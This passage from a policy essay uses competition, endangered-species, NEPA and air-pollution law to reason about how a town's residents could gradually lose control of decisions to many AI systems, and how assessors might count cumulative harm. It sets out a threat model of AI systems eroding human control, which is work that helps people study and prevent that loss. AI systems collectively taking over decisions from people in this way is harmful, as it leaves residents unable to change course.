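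HB also pointed out that shops could leave on two months' notice. But its agreements lasted eight years on average, so the judges gave little weight to the right to leave. A town's right to cancel a software contract deserves the same scepticism if nobody there can still do the work the software does.

Mars had exclusive freezers of its own. According to one survey, it supplied 11 per cent of the freezers that manufacturers provided to Irish shops, but its share of ice-cream sales was 4 to 5 per cent. Under the 5 per cent rule, its network would generally count as insignificant, even though the freezers, not the sales, kept rivals out.

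### Applying the test to the town

The first step works well in the town. The assessor considers all fifty systems together and finds that they jointly cause a serious loss, because the residents can no longer change course.

Suppose the assessor then treats any system as insignificant if it caused 5 per cent or less of that loss. Each system accounts for one decision in fifty, or 2 per cent, so the assessor releases all fifty and holds none of them responsible for a loss the residents have proved. This is only an analogy, because the legal 5 per cent is a share of the market, not of the harm. But if the town's 100 decisions were the "market", each system's share would be even smaller, at 1 per cent.

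Acting earlier would not help, because at no point could an assessor both find the loss and hold a system responsible. A system's share of the joint loss is above 5 per cent only while there are fewer than twenty systems. At that stage the residents still hold more than 80 decisions, so the assessor would find nothing wrong at the first step. The assessor would find a serious loss only when the forty-first system arrives, and by then each system's share has fallen to 2.4 per cent.

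The coverage figures are more useful here. If the town began a review once AI systems had taken 30 per cent of its decisions, the review would start at the thirtieth arrival, eleven before the damage. With a 40 per cent threshold, it would start only one arrival before the damage.

### Repairing the second step

One remedy is to count all of an operator's systems together, as the Court of Justice did with the contracts of each brewery and its group. How well this works depends on who supplies the systems.

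| Who supplies the fifty systems | Share of the loss | Released under a 5% rule | Decisions residents hold if the others withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 companies with one each | 2% each | all | 50 |
| 25 companies with two each | 4% each | all | 50 |
| One with five, 45 with one each | 10%, and 2% each | the 45 small ones | 55 |
| One with ten, 40 with one each | 20%, and 2% each | the 40 small ones | 60 |
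| Ten companies with five each | 10% each | none | 100 |

If one supplier provides five systems, the assessor does find a significant contributor, but removing that supplier's systems still leaves the residents five decisions short. If the supplier provides ten, removing them gives the residents just enough decisions.

Companies might avoid such a count by working through nominally independent firms. In *Roberts*, the Court of First Instance set out when a small brewery's pubs count as part of a national brewery's network. The small brewery must be obliged to buy from the national one, on terms so restrictive that other breweries can hardly reach its pubs. An assessor could apply a similar rule to small AI suppliers whose contracts tie them to one developer's model.

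The assessor could instead lower the threshold and treat only shares below 2 per cent as insignificant, which would catch all fifty systems. But if the same loss were divided equally among a hundred systems, each would have a 1 per cent share and all would escape again. Any fixed percentage has this weakness, and a very low one makes trivial contributors defend themselves even when a few large companies have done nearly all the damage.

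A better test is whether everyone below the threshold could together cause the loss. In the guidelines' retail example, the ten small rivals could not, so releasing them is safe. The small suppliers in the town could, so the assessor could release at most forty systems, which would leave the residents with exactly 60 decisions. But because the systems are identical, the assessor would have no principled way to choose which ten to remove. A cap on the total loss raises the same problem. Contract length might help if it differed between suppliers, because the Court of Justice held that a contract of manifestly excessive length, compared with the market average, falls under the prohibition.

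A regulation exempts many supply contracts from the competition rules in advance. The Commission can also remove that exemption for every company using a similar restriction if such restrictions cover more than 50 per cent of a market. Removal only returns their contracts to the ordinary rules, under which insignificant contributors are still not in breach. The town would not meet the threshold, because it has lost exactly half of its decisions and the threshold is more than half.

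Charging every contributor a share avoids the threshold. Competition law doesn't do this in the two-step test, which treats a brewery's contracts as either prohibited or allowed, but a regulator with the power to levy charges could. If returning one decision costs *c*, covering staff, training and compensation for the supplier that withdraws, then returning the ten that the residents need costs 10*c*, and each of the fifty suppliers owes *c*/5. This sum depends on the cost of repair, so nobody has to put a price on lost control, as they would when setting damages for harm already done. Because all fifty suppliers pay, nobody has to single out ten guilty systems either, and the residents can choose which ten decisions they most want back.

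## Salmon and dams on the Columbia River

The United States Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids a federal agency to take an action that is likely to threaten a protected species' survival. This is stricter than requiring a supplier to pay its share of a repair bill, which lets the supplier go on running its system. The officials who judge the agency's action must account for the harm that dams, farms, fishing and towns have already done. In the Pacific Northwest, people have argued in court for about thirty years over how to account for that harm.

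### The duty and the environmental baseline

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to ensure that whatever it authorises, funds or carries out "is not likely to jeopardize the continued existence" of a species the government has listed as endangered or threatened. For salmon, the agency must first consult the National Marine Fisheries Service, whose biologists write a "biological opinion". If they think jeopardy is likely, the agency has to change its plan.

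An action jeopardizes a species if it would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild. To decide this, the biologists start from the environmental baseline, which includes the past and present effects of all government and private activity in the area. It also includes the expected effects of federal projects that have already been through consultation. The biologists then add the effects of the proposed action and of other activities they expect, and consider how the total would affect the species in its current state.

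The baseline moves because each approved project becomes part of the starting point for the next. This does no harm as long as the biologists actually add each new project's losses to the earlier ones, so that the total still includes them all.

*The Environmental Baseline vs. The Proposed Action*, an article by the law firm Stoel Rives that supports the dam operators' view, quotes an example from the wildlife agencies' consultation handbook. Ten years after a dam is built, its owner needs a federal permit to add a second turbine. The turbine is the proposed action, and the effects of the existing dam belong to the baseline, because the dam would be there with or without the turbine. If the dam kills 400 of every 1,000 young fish that pass it and the turbine would kill another 20, the biologists attribute only the 20 to the turbine, but they must also ask whether the population can survive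 losing 420.

For a new operating licence, however, the handbook treats the dam's future operation as the proposed action, so the effects of that operation are not part of the baseline.

### The 2004 opinion

Salmon and steelhead (a trout that spends part of its life at sea) hatch in the Columbia River and its tributaries, swim to the Pacific and return to spawn. Young salmon from the upper Snake River, the Columbia's main tributary, once reached the ocean in two or three days. According to KSAT's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake River dam operations* (2026), they must now pass eight dams, which can take weeks and gives predators more time to catch them. Turbines and warm reservoirs also harm the fish.

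In 2000 the Fisheries Service concluded that running the federal dams as planned would jeopardize eight species. It thought that hatcheries, better habitat and other measures would prevent this, but in 2003 a judge ruled that the agency had relied on measures that were not certain to happen. The agency changed its method when it redid the analysis in 2004.

The agency included the dams in the baseline, along with operations for irrigation, flood control and power that it regarded as mandatory once the dams existed. It then imagined a "reference operation", in which the same dams ran in the way best for the fish, and compared the operators' plan with that. It intended to look at the wider condition of the fish only if the plan came out appreciably worse. By this method it found that the plan for 2004 to 2014 would not jeopardize any of the thirteen listed salmon and steelhead populations.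 The agency reached this result by attributing much less of the harm to the plan, not by finding that the fish were doing better or that the dams were doing less harm.

The reference operation did address the difficulty of defining "doing nothing" for a dam, where water has to go somewhere and someone has to decide where. A dam run as harmlessly as possible is a reasonable default. But that baseline depends on which operations the agency treats as unavoidable, and the agency admitted that it chose this approach to avoid working out exactly how much discretion the operators had.

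### The appeal court's reasons

In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2007, amended 2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with a lower court that the 2004 analysis was unlawful.

The judges rejected the claim that the operations were mandatory. Congress had told the operators to control floods and generate power, but not how to control the floods or how much power to generate. The operators therefore had choices, and the effects of those choices were part of the action under review.

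The judges also objected to assessing the plan "in a vacuum". If biologists did a full analysis only when a plan was appreciably worse than existing conditions, the test would have the same fault as the town's 2 per cent rule, because a species could die out through a series of steps that were each small enough to pass. The court called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and held that preventing it was one of the Act's purposes.

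The Fisheries Service feared that counting all the existing harm would block every federal action once a species was in trouble. The Ninth Circuit replied that an agency jeopardizes a species only if it makes the species' condition worse. The agency may still take actions that help or add no harm, but it may not push a struggling species towards extinction or worsen the condition of one already in jeopardy. This applies however small the agency's share of the blame for the decline. European competition law is more lenient because it excuses small contributors.

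An official applying this rule in the town would approve the first forty systems and refuse the forty-first. If the town already had forty-one, the official would still refuse the forty-second, so the last nine suppliers could no longer argue that the damage was already complete. But the rule doesn't share out the forty places, so the earliest suppliers can use up the whole margin.

The court also found that the agency had failed to consider recovery properly. A species can survive with little chance of recovering, so a plan that leaves the number of survivors unchanged may still do serious harm. Similarly, an AI system can erode human control without taking over any new decisions, by making it harder for the residents to take back old ones.

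### What an operator can still change

The agencies and the dam operators have a serious argument. A dam built decades ago is already part of the river, and its current operators did not decide to build it. If biologists count its existence as an effect of next year's operating plan, they hold the operators responsible for somebody else's decision. Stoel Rives points out that the Act exempts construction that began before 10 November 1978 from consultation. The article also describes a 2003 case about rebuilding a dam that had stood since 1917 and that fish could not get past. The biologists counted only the temporary effects of the rebuilding, and the court accepted this.

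Reconstructing an older baseline can also be impractical. In a case about a different river, the Ninth Circuit thought it contrary to common sense to make a dam's owner recreate the environment of fifty years earlier, because land use, water flows and fish species had all changed since then.

The wildlife agencies also rely on the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*, which held that section 7 covers only actions over which an agency has discretion. If a statute requires an agency to do something, the agency has no power to ensure that doing it will be harmless.

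The Ninth Circuit amended its salmon opinion after that decision. In the first version, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the judges held that every aspect of the dams' operation, and any structural change to them, was within the operators' discretion. In the narrower amended version, they placed the dams' existence in the baseline and treated their operation as discretionary.

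Both sides accept that operators should answer for what they can change, but they disagree about how much that is. In an earlier salmon case, a judge rejected the idea that the dams were as uncontrollable as the weather, since engineers had spent decades adding fish ladders and bypasses. The answer also depends on who is asking, because a legislature may be able to change things that an operator cannot.

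The principle is riskier when applied to a loss of control. Once the residents can no longer take decisions back, they might have to include every existing system in the baseline, like the dams. If the baseline includes whatever people can't undo, an assessor who looks only at changes from it will miss the losses that are hardest to reverse. The Ninth Circuit's approach reduces this danger because the biologists still have to add new harm to old, regardless of who caused the old harm or whether anyone can repair it.

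### "Trending toward recovery"

The Fisheries Service adopted another test in 2008 and used it again in its 2014 opinion. Under this test, a plan counted as compatible with a population's recovery if the population was "trending toward recovery", meaning that certain measures of its growth rate would be above 1.0. A population with a growth rate of 1.0 only replaces itself.

In 2016 Judge Michael Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon rejected this test in a later round of the same lawsuit. A growth rate of 1.001 would pass whether a population had 100,000 fish or 100, yet a small population can die out through inbreeding or one bad year. The agency said that no single figure above 1.0 would suit every population. Simon answered that nothing required the agency to use a single figure, and that a team of scientists it had set up had already worked out minimum viable numbers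 for nearly all the populations. He held that without even a rough target and date, the agency could not rationally conclude that its measures were enough.

The test required improvement instead of a set level. Suppose the town's residents, who hold 50 decisions, get one back every ten years. They are trending toward recovery, but they will wait a century before they can change course.

Simon also ordered the dam operators to prepare a new environmental impact statement. (Such statements have a baseline of their own, the no-action alternative, which has caused trouble in disputes over coal.)

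### New definitions and the 2026 injunction

In 2019 the wildlife agencies redefined the baseline as the condition of the species "without the consequences" of the proposed action. The new definition included the effects of existing facilities and continuing activities that the agency proposing the action has no discretion to modify. In 2024 the wildlife agencies made small wording changes, such as removing "ongoing", which they said did not alter the meaning.

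In *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to restore the 2019 wording about discretion. Under the proposal, biologists would evaluate the baseline at the time of the proposed action, and the baseline would refer to the species' "current condition" as it would be without the action's consequences. For a new turbine, the current condition and the condition without the action are nearly the same. They differ for a dam that has run for decades, because the river's current condition already reflects the operations under review.

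This difference was central to the next round of the salmon case. In 2020 the Fisheries Service again found no jeopardy. The parties paused the lawsuit to negotiate and reached an agreement in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew from it in 2025. The plaintiffs, including conservation and fishing groups and the state of Oregon, then asked for an injunction.

Judge Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon granted part of what the plaintiffs wanted in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026). The order explains their objection to the baseline with an example. If a dam normally kills 1,000 fish and a new plan would kill 900, then judged only by the change, the plan saves 100 fish. But it would still kill 900, which may be enough to jeopardize the fish if there are only 1,100.

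Renewing contracts in the town could cause the same confusion. Suppose one company supplied ten of the fifty systems, its contracts expire, and it offers to renew nine. Compared with the present, the renewal returns one decision to the residents, raising their total from 50 to 51. Compared with letting all ten contracts lapse, it lowers their total from 60 to 51, and they lose the ability to change course.

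The federal agencies argued that their method followed the 2019 definition and that, unlike in 2004, they had used no reference operation. They also thought the plaintiffs should have to identify which discretionary operations were wrongly in the baseline. Simon was not persuaded, because the 2020 opinion repeated the rule about discretion many times without identifying which operations were discretionary, and in practice it analysed only the changes. In a preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on this point and on three others.

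Schick (2026), in *Judge orders protective measures for Columbia River salmon*, reports that the dams must generate less power and let more water past, largely as under the cancelled agreement. A group representing ports and shipping objected that this could hinder navigation. The size of the change depends on the baseline. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Dire Situation These Species Are Facing* (2026) explains that the court thought its order essentially maintained the status quo because the reservoirs would stay at the previous year's levels. But the government had planned to raise them and send less water over the dams. The federal agencies appealed on 27 March 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

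Three days later, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down three provisions of the consultation rules. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act Evolving* reports that these included the definitions of "effects of the action" and of "destruction or adverse modification" of habitat. A witness had described how officials disregarded damage to 19.37 miles of Gulf sturgeon habitat because they were only 3.9 per cent of the total. Twenty-six projects of that size could use up all the habitat, and officials could disregard the damage from each one for the same reason.

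The wildlife agencies told that court they expected to submit their new rules by the end of October 2026. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would define the environmental baseline in the Act itself.

### Forgetting and resetting

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the habit of judging fish stocks against those at the start of one's own career. Each generation starts with smaller stocks and takes them as normal, so the standard falls without anyone deciding to lower it. Pauly recommended taking old accounts, including anecdotes, seriously because they record what the newer data leave out.

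In the Columbia litigation, the baseline moved mainly because of the method officials chose, not because people forgot the past. The biologists knew that the dams killed young fish, and they had records of earlier opinions that reached the opposite conclusion. A younger or better-informed staff applying the same method would have got the same answer. AI developers choose a similar method when they compare a new model only with the previous release.

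The two problems need different remedies, though one can make the other worse. People in the town who grew up after the timetable software arrived may never think of the buses as something residents could decide about. Reading old council minutes could correct that. But an official applying the 2 per cent rule would still have to approve the fiftieth system, even knowing the town's whole history.

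## Coal leases in Wyoming and the claim that someone else would mine the coal

Unlike the Endangered Species Act, which can stop a project, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 only requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects and publish the results before they decide. An agency may still choose the more harmful option if it discloses rational reasons for doing so. To describe a project's effects, the agency needs something to compare the project with, so an environmental impact statement includes a "no action" alternative.

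For a proposed project, the no-action alternative is that the project does not go ahead. This is the closest legal equivalent of the non-deployment baseline, and it raises the same question of what others would do. In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, told agencies to include predictable actions by others. If refusing permission for a railroad would lead someone to build a road and use trucks instead, the no-action alternative includes the trucks. This is sensible, because leaving them out would make refusal look cleaner than it is. But it also lets an agency argue that refusing a project would achieve nothing.

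### Adding the increment to everything else

The Council's 1978 regulations also required agencies to consider cumulative impact. They defined this as the impact of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", no matter who carries those out.

Whether this definition produces a warning depends on which future systems count as foreseeable. Suppose an official in the town applies it to the tenth AI system. The increment is one decision, and past actions account for nine more. If the official can foresee the other forty systems, the total is 50, and the warning comes thirty-one systems before the residents lose the ability to change course. If the official knows of only five more applications, the total is 15 and nothing looks wrong.

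*Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook for people who write these assessments, attributes much continuing environmental damage to small effects that add up. It reports that decisions by more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

The Council on Environmental Quality's handbook tells assessors to use the no-action alternative as the baseline for cumulative effects. But its chapter on existing conditions, *Describing the Affected Environment*, says baseline conditions should include past cumulative effects as far as feasible. The assessor describes how much stress a resource can withstand, then lists the stresses on it and compares them with legal limits. For a proposed mine at Castle Mountain in California, officials listed 26 existing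 and planned activities, including grazing leases, microwave towers and an off-road race to Las Vegas.

Old records show the trend and how close the resource is to a threshold. In the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, for example, a comparison of maps from 1935 and 1981 showed that the total length of roads had increased twelvefold. An assessor who followed this advice in the town would record the original 100 decisions, the rate of loss and the threshold of 60. The baseline would include the earlier losses, as in the salmon cases, but readers of the assessment could see them.

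The handbook was never binding. Ahmad, in *The Baseline Bar*, complains that NEPA doesn't independently require agencies to set a legal baseline. She proposes a "baseline bar", a set of environmental, social and economic measures. If a project failed them, the recommendation would be no action.

### Four leases in the Powder River Basin

The Bureau of Land Management, which leases out federal coal, approved leases for four tracts in Wyoming's Powder River Basin after completing an impact statement in 2010. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal. Mining them would extend the lives of two mines that the Bureau expected to produce 230 million tons a year together, about 19.7 per cent of the country's output. Burning a year's output from the two mines would release roughly 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, equal to about 6 per cent of US emissions in 2008.

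The Bureau compared leasing with no action and found no appreciable difference in national emissions. It expected demand for electricity to grow and coal to remain the largest source. It reasoned that many other mines could supply the coal, so power stations would burn the same amount either way.

Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), Judge Briscoe, writing for the Tenth Circuit appeals court, called the claim that someone else would mine the coal a "perfect substitution" assumption and rejected it on two grounds.

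One was that the Bureau had cited nothing to show that other mines could replace 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. It hadn't examined how fast they could produce coal or how much more their coal would cost, although it had written that the replacement coal would be more expensive.

The court also held that the assumption was irrational in itself, because it contradicted basic supply and demand. If a fifth of the supply disappears and the replacement costs more, the price rises, and some power companies switch to other fuels. One of the Bureau's main sources was a 2008 forecast by the government's Energy Information Administration. In one of its scenarios, higher mining and transport costs made coal 52 per cent more expensive in 2030 than in the main forecast, and the country used 16 per cent less of it.

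The ruling was fairly narrow. The court did not estimate how far emissions would fall without the leases or require the Bureau to use a computer model to find out. An agency could still have said that other mines would replace most of the coal if it had good evidence for that. The court also left the leases in force, partly because companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

Wyoming had tried to defend the assumption by arguing that the replacement coal would come from elsewhere in the same basin, where it is just as cheap. That would make replacement more plausible, but the Bureau had never made this argument. The Bureau also controls much of the basin, so to the extent that the replacement coal needed new federal leases, it would have been treating its own future approvals as something it could not prevent. E&E News describes perfect substitution as an "oft-cited theory" in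 federal coal leasing. An agency that applied it to every lease could justify each one by assuming that the other leases would supply the same amount of coal anyway.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Let G be the gross effect of an action, and let s be the share of that effect that would happen anyway because someone else would step in. Then

net effect = (1 − s) × G

The share s is a share of the effect, not of the tonnage. If, without the leases, half of the missing electricity came from other coal and half from gas, which emits about half as much carbon dioxide, s would be 0.75. The Bureau in effect assumed that s was 1.

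Economists can estimate the share of the coal itself that other mines would replace from two quantities. If a 1 per cent rise in price makes other mines produce e per cent more and makes buyers use d per cent less, then for a small withdrawal of supply

replaced share = e / (e + d)

The scenario in the 2008 forecast implies that d is about 0.3 (16 divided by 52). If e were 1, other mines would replace 77 per cent of the coal, and if e were 3, they would replace 91 per cent. Even at 91 per cent, withdrawing the coal would avoid about 35 million of the 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, less whatever the substitute fuels emit. The formula is only a rough guide for a withdrawal as large as a fifth of the supply. But the Bureau's assumption of full replacement was extreme, since the formula gives 100 per cent only if buyers ignore the price or other mines can expand without limit at the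 same cost.

If all fifty operators in the town claim that s equals 1, their charges again add up to zero despite the 50 lost decisions.

All of the claims can be true. Suppose ten rival firms are waiting, each able to take over one decision. Any operator can truthfully say that if it alone withdrew, a rival would take its place. If all fifty withdrew, however, the rivals could take only ten decisions, and the residents would hold 90. The residents therefore hold 40 fewer decisions because of the fifty systems, and s for the whole group is 0.2. Twenty withdrawals would be enough to bring the residents back to 60 decisions.

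So a value of s means little unless whoever claims it says how many others are also withdrawing, because rivals can easily replace the output of one small mine but would struggle to replace that of a whole coalfield.

It also matters who makes the claim. A supplier usually can't stop its rivals, and AI developers say much the same about theirs. But a rival supplier would also need the town hall to sign its contract. If the town hall is free to refuse both contracts, it can't use the rival's as a reason for signing the first.

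Replacement also takes time. If fifty rivals each needed two years to install a system, turning away the original fifty would still let the residents keep fifty decisions for two more years. An assessor who looked only at the final state would miss this delay, which might be long enough to train staff or change the rules.

### The Bureau's second attempt

Replacement is most plausible when other suppliers have spare capacity at a similar cost and buyers have no substitute for the product. The Bureau of Land Management's *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018), a draft the agency prepared after losing the case, looked for evidence of both conditions.

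It found that American mines could have produced 1,372.9 million tons in 2008 and were running at 85.2 per cent of capacity. That left about 200 million tons of spare capacity, a little short of the 230 million at issue. The Bureau fairly pointed out that the two mines had about ten years of coal left, so other mines and the power companies had time to adjust. By 2016 the case that other mines could replace the coal was stronger, because demand had fallen and mines had far more idle capacity. But capacity alone doesn't show what the extra coal would cost.

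The companies paid the government more than $1.5 billion for three of the leases, or over a dollar for every ton of coal in the ground. They are unlikely to have paid that much if they could have got equally good coal elsewhere at no extra cost. However, the coal was worth more to them than to most buyers because it lay next to their existing mines.

The Bureau also cited studies showing that power companies respond only weakly to the price of coal, since a coal plant can't easily burn anything else. This evidence is relevant because a small d brings the replaced share closer to 1. But the same assessment explains that cheap shale gas led power companies to use idle gas plants instead of coal plants. The Bureau had relied on a forecast that coal would supply about 47 per cent of electricity in 2017, but the actual share was 30 per cent. Relative prices evidently mattered a good deal over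 those years.

The Bureau's weakest argument was that leasing had not increased emissions because coal production and emissions fell after the lease sales. This compares emissions with their level at an earlier date instead of with the no-action baseline. Gas prices and new regulations were reducing coal use anyway, so the question was whether it would have fallen further without the leases.

The Bureau of Land Management conceded in the draft that another fuel might have replaced some of the coal, but it kept the original conclusion that refusing the leases would not significantly affect national emissions. The agency announced in *BLM Wyoming finalizes environmental assessment on Wright Area coal leasing decisions* that the final version had resolved the problems the court identified.

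Cases where somebody refused would be better evidence. The town could look for a neighbour that turned down timetable software and check whether another supplier arrived, how soon, and on what terms. If it can't find one, it could ask to see the rival bids. A competitor's firm offer at the same price, with a delivery date, supports a replacement claim much better than a general statement that the market is competitive.

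### Oil wells in Surrey

Courts can also hold a project responsible for its gross effect. A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey, in southern England, over twenty years. The county council approved the plan after considering the greenhouse gases released at the site but not those from burning the oil. In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that this was unlawful.

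Everyone in the case agreed that if the project went ahead, somebody would inevitably burn the oil, and that the council could estimate the emissions. For the majority, that made the emissions an effect of the project. The majority assumed the wells would be built and traced what would then happen to the oil. The Tenth Circuit had instead compared a world with the leases to one without them, which is why substitution was so important there. The UK Supreme Court's summary of *Finch* does not discuss substitution.

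Gross charges add up across projects. If every oil well counts the emissions from its own oil, the sum for all wells equals the emissions from all the oil, and no operator can reduce its figure by pointing to another. But an official can't tell from a gross figure how much refusing one project would help. Refiners and airlines could also count the same emissions, so adding charges from different stages of the supply chain would count those emissions more than once.

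The majority limited its approach to effects that can be traced with reasonable confidence. Steel has many possible uses, so an assessment of a steelworks might reasonably leave out the emissions from cars and aircraft that contain its steel. Timetable software is like the oil because its supplier knows which decision it will take over. A general-purpose AI model is more like the steel because it can be used in many ways.

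Lord Sales, dissenting, thought the requirement disproportionate. He also argued that national governments deal with emissions from burning fuel and that a local planning authority shouldn't base decisions on its own views about them. This division of labour is reasonable if the national government actually keeps track of the total.

### The retreat from cumulative review

In 2020, the US Council on Environmental Quality deleted the definition of cumulative impact and told agencies that a but-for connection was not enough to make them responsible for an effect. AFPM, a fuel industry group, had complained in its *Comments on the Council on Environmental Quality’s (CEQ) Proposed Rule* that reviews had become "overly expansive". It cited a finding that permitting delays cost a typical mining project over a third of its economic value, and added that slow reviews also delay renewable energy.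 The Environmental Protection Network (2020) objected that the proposed rule would weaken the pressure on agencies to consider long-term harm.

The Council on Environmental Quality restored cumulative effects to its NEPA regulations in 2022. In February 2025, under President Trump, it moved to rescind all of those regulations, and it finalized the rescission in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Council has also withdrawn its 1981 guidance, including the example of the railroad and the trucks.

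Meanwhile, the US Supreme Court had narrowed the Act in a case about an 88-mile railway to serve the oil-producing Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal Surface Transportation Board for not fully considering the effects of oil drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They held that the Board did not have to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place. They also told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and detail of a review, as long as their choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness", as quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*.

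Less than a year after *Finch*, the American court took nearly the opposite view of downstream harm. An agency today might not have to defend the Wyoming Bureau's argument, because it could try to leave out power-station emissions altogether.

Justice Kavanaugh's reasons for narrower review were partly practical. According to SCOTUSblog, he wrote that long reviews make projects more expensive and that fewer are completed as a result. He also noted that the Board had no authority over the drilling and refining projects. There is little point in making an agency study harm for years if it cannot prevent it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but criticised the majority for relying on policy.

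Two Interior Department employees, Magee and Nesbit (2008), made a more moderate proposal in *Proximate Causation and the No Action Alternative Trajectory in Cumulative Effects Analysis*. An agency would first check whether its project has a reasonable probability of affecting a given resource, and skip the cumulative analysis if it doesn't. Otherwise the agency would predict what will happen to the resource under no action, including the effects of everyone else's past and foreseeable projects, and then add the effects of its own project. This avoids a lot of useless paperwork while still accounting for the total effect on the resource.

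It would still give an awkward result for the town's forty-first system. If the official foresees the last nine systems, the residents will end up with 51 decisions if the forty-first is refused and 50 if it goes ahead. The forecast correctly shows that they are about to lose the ability to change course, but it also suggests that refusing this one application won't prevent that. The official needs the power to act on the other nine, or at least a way to alert someone who has it.

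Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that agencies need not analyse the effects of upstream or downstream projects outside their control. The main difficulty with this limit is that every review could be accurate and still miss the total effect, as would happen if each of the 400 agencies around San Francisco Bay left out whatever the others control.

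Congress had amended NEPA in 2023, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Questions and Answers on the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023's Amendments* notes that the Act now refers to the "reasonably foreseeable effects" of a proposed action. The amendments also wrote the no-action alternative into the Act, so that alternative survived the rescission. The 1978 definition of cumulative impact existed only in the regulations. An official who followed only the Act would still have to compare 51 decisions with 50 for the town's last system, but no government-wide rule would require adding the other 49.

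## Fixed dates and shared limits in air pollution law

The US Clean Air Act makes officials count a new source's pollution together with that of other sources. In areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require, the Act's Prevention of Significant Deterioration programme fixes a starting level of pollution and limits how far all later sources together may raise it. Dutch officials who license sources of nitrogen also use a past date for comparison. For years, however, they let each farm or factory compare its plans with its own old permit, even where nature reserves were already receiving too much nitrogen.

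### A shared allowance

If the national standards were the only limit, companies could gradually pollute a region with very clean air until it barely met them. The Clean Air Act therefore adds a tighter limit, called an increment, which is the most that a pollutant's concentration may rise above a legally defined baseline (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2007). All companies that start or expand operations after the baseline date share the same increment.

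eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal rule, gives these increments for sulphur dioxide and for PM2.5, meaning particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

| Pollutant and averaging period | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, one year | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 2 | 9 | 18 |
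| Sulphur dioxide, one year | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 24 hours | 5 | 91 | 182 |
| Sulphur dioxide, 3 hours | 25 | 512 | 700 |

Class I includes the larger national parks and wilderness areas, and most other places start in Class II. A state can accept dirtier air to allow more industry by moving an area to Class III, but only after a public hearing and with the approval of the governor and of local governments representing most of the residents.

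The national standards still apply as a ceiling. If the air in an area barely met them on the baseline date, companies could reach the ceiling before using up the increment. The Act (U.S. Code, 2013) requires limits on both the increase in pollution and its total concentration.

### Three dates

The baseline concentration depends on three dates, which differ from one pollutant to another. For sulphur dioxide, the major-source baseline date is 6 January 1975 and the trigger date is 7 August 1977. The minor-source baseline date varies by area. It is the first day after the trigger date on which a company submits a complete application for a large new source or a major expansion affecting the area.

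Suppose the first application in a county came in March 1985. A small boiler that opened in 1980 is part of the baseline, and one that opened in 1990 uses up some of the increment. A power station that a company began building in 1976 also uses up some of the increment, even if it was running by 1985, because construction started after the major-source date. This rule kept companies from getting a large new plant counted in the baseline by finishing it before the first application. If the 1980 boiler closes, the reduction in emissions frees up increment for other sources.

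The rules treat small sources more generously. A county's baseline effectively moves to include their growth until the county receives its first application, and then it becomes fixed. For PM2.5, the trigger date is 20 October 2011, so a county that received its first application in October 2026 would include fifteen years of small-source growth in its baseline.

### A permit application

Suppose a company wants to build a cement plant in a Class II county. The plant could emit 150 tons of PM2.5 a year, above the 100 tons at which a cement plant counts as a major source.

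The company must first show that it will use the best available control technology, which must reduce emissions as much as officials consider achievable after considering cost and other effects. This requirement applies even if no one has used any of the increment. The company also needs data on existing air quality, normally from a year of monitoring.

The company then has to model the effect of its emissions together with all the other increases and reductions that count toward the increment. Suppose those other changes have raised the annual PM2.5 concentration by 3.1 micrograms per cubic meter at the worst-affected spot. If the plant would add 0.7, the total would be 3.8, which is within the annual increment of 4. If it would add 1.0, the total would be 4.1, and officials would have to refuse the permit unless the company cut its emissions or another source reduced its own. An earlier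 applicant could have received a permit for the same emissions.

The company must also meet the 24-hour increment and the national standards, and report likely damage to visibility, soils and vegetation. If the plant might affect a national park, officials must notify the park's federal manager at least 60 days before any public hearing. The manager can argue that the plant would harm the park even though it stays within the increment, and if the EPA agrees, it must refuse the permit. A company can also ask to exceed the increment, up to a higher limit, by showing that this would not harm the park. Officials can therefore be stricter or more lenient than the increment when it is a poor guide to the damage.

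The town's equivalent is an allowance of 40 decisions, counted from the opening date. The official, who admitted all fifty systems under the 2 per cent rule, now admits forty and refuses the forty-first, so the residents keep the 60 decisions they need.

A shared limit also greatly weakens the replacement claim. If one of the forty suppliers withdraws and a rival takes its place, the rival uses the same unit of the allowance, so the total can't rise. The official doesn't have to predict what rivals would do, and nobody has to pick ten culprits afterwards.

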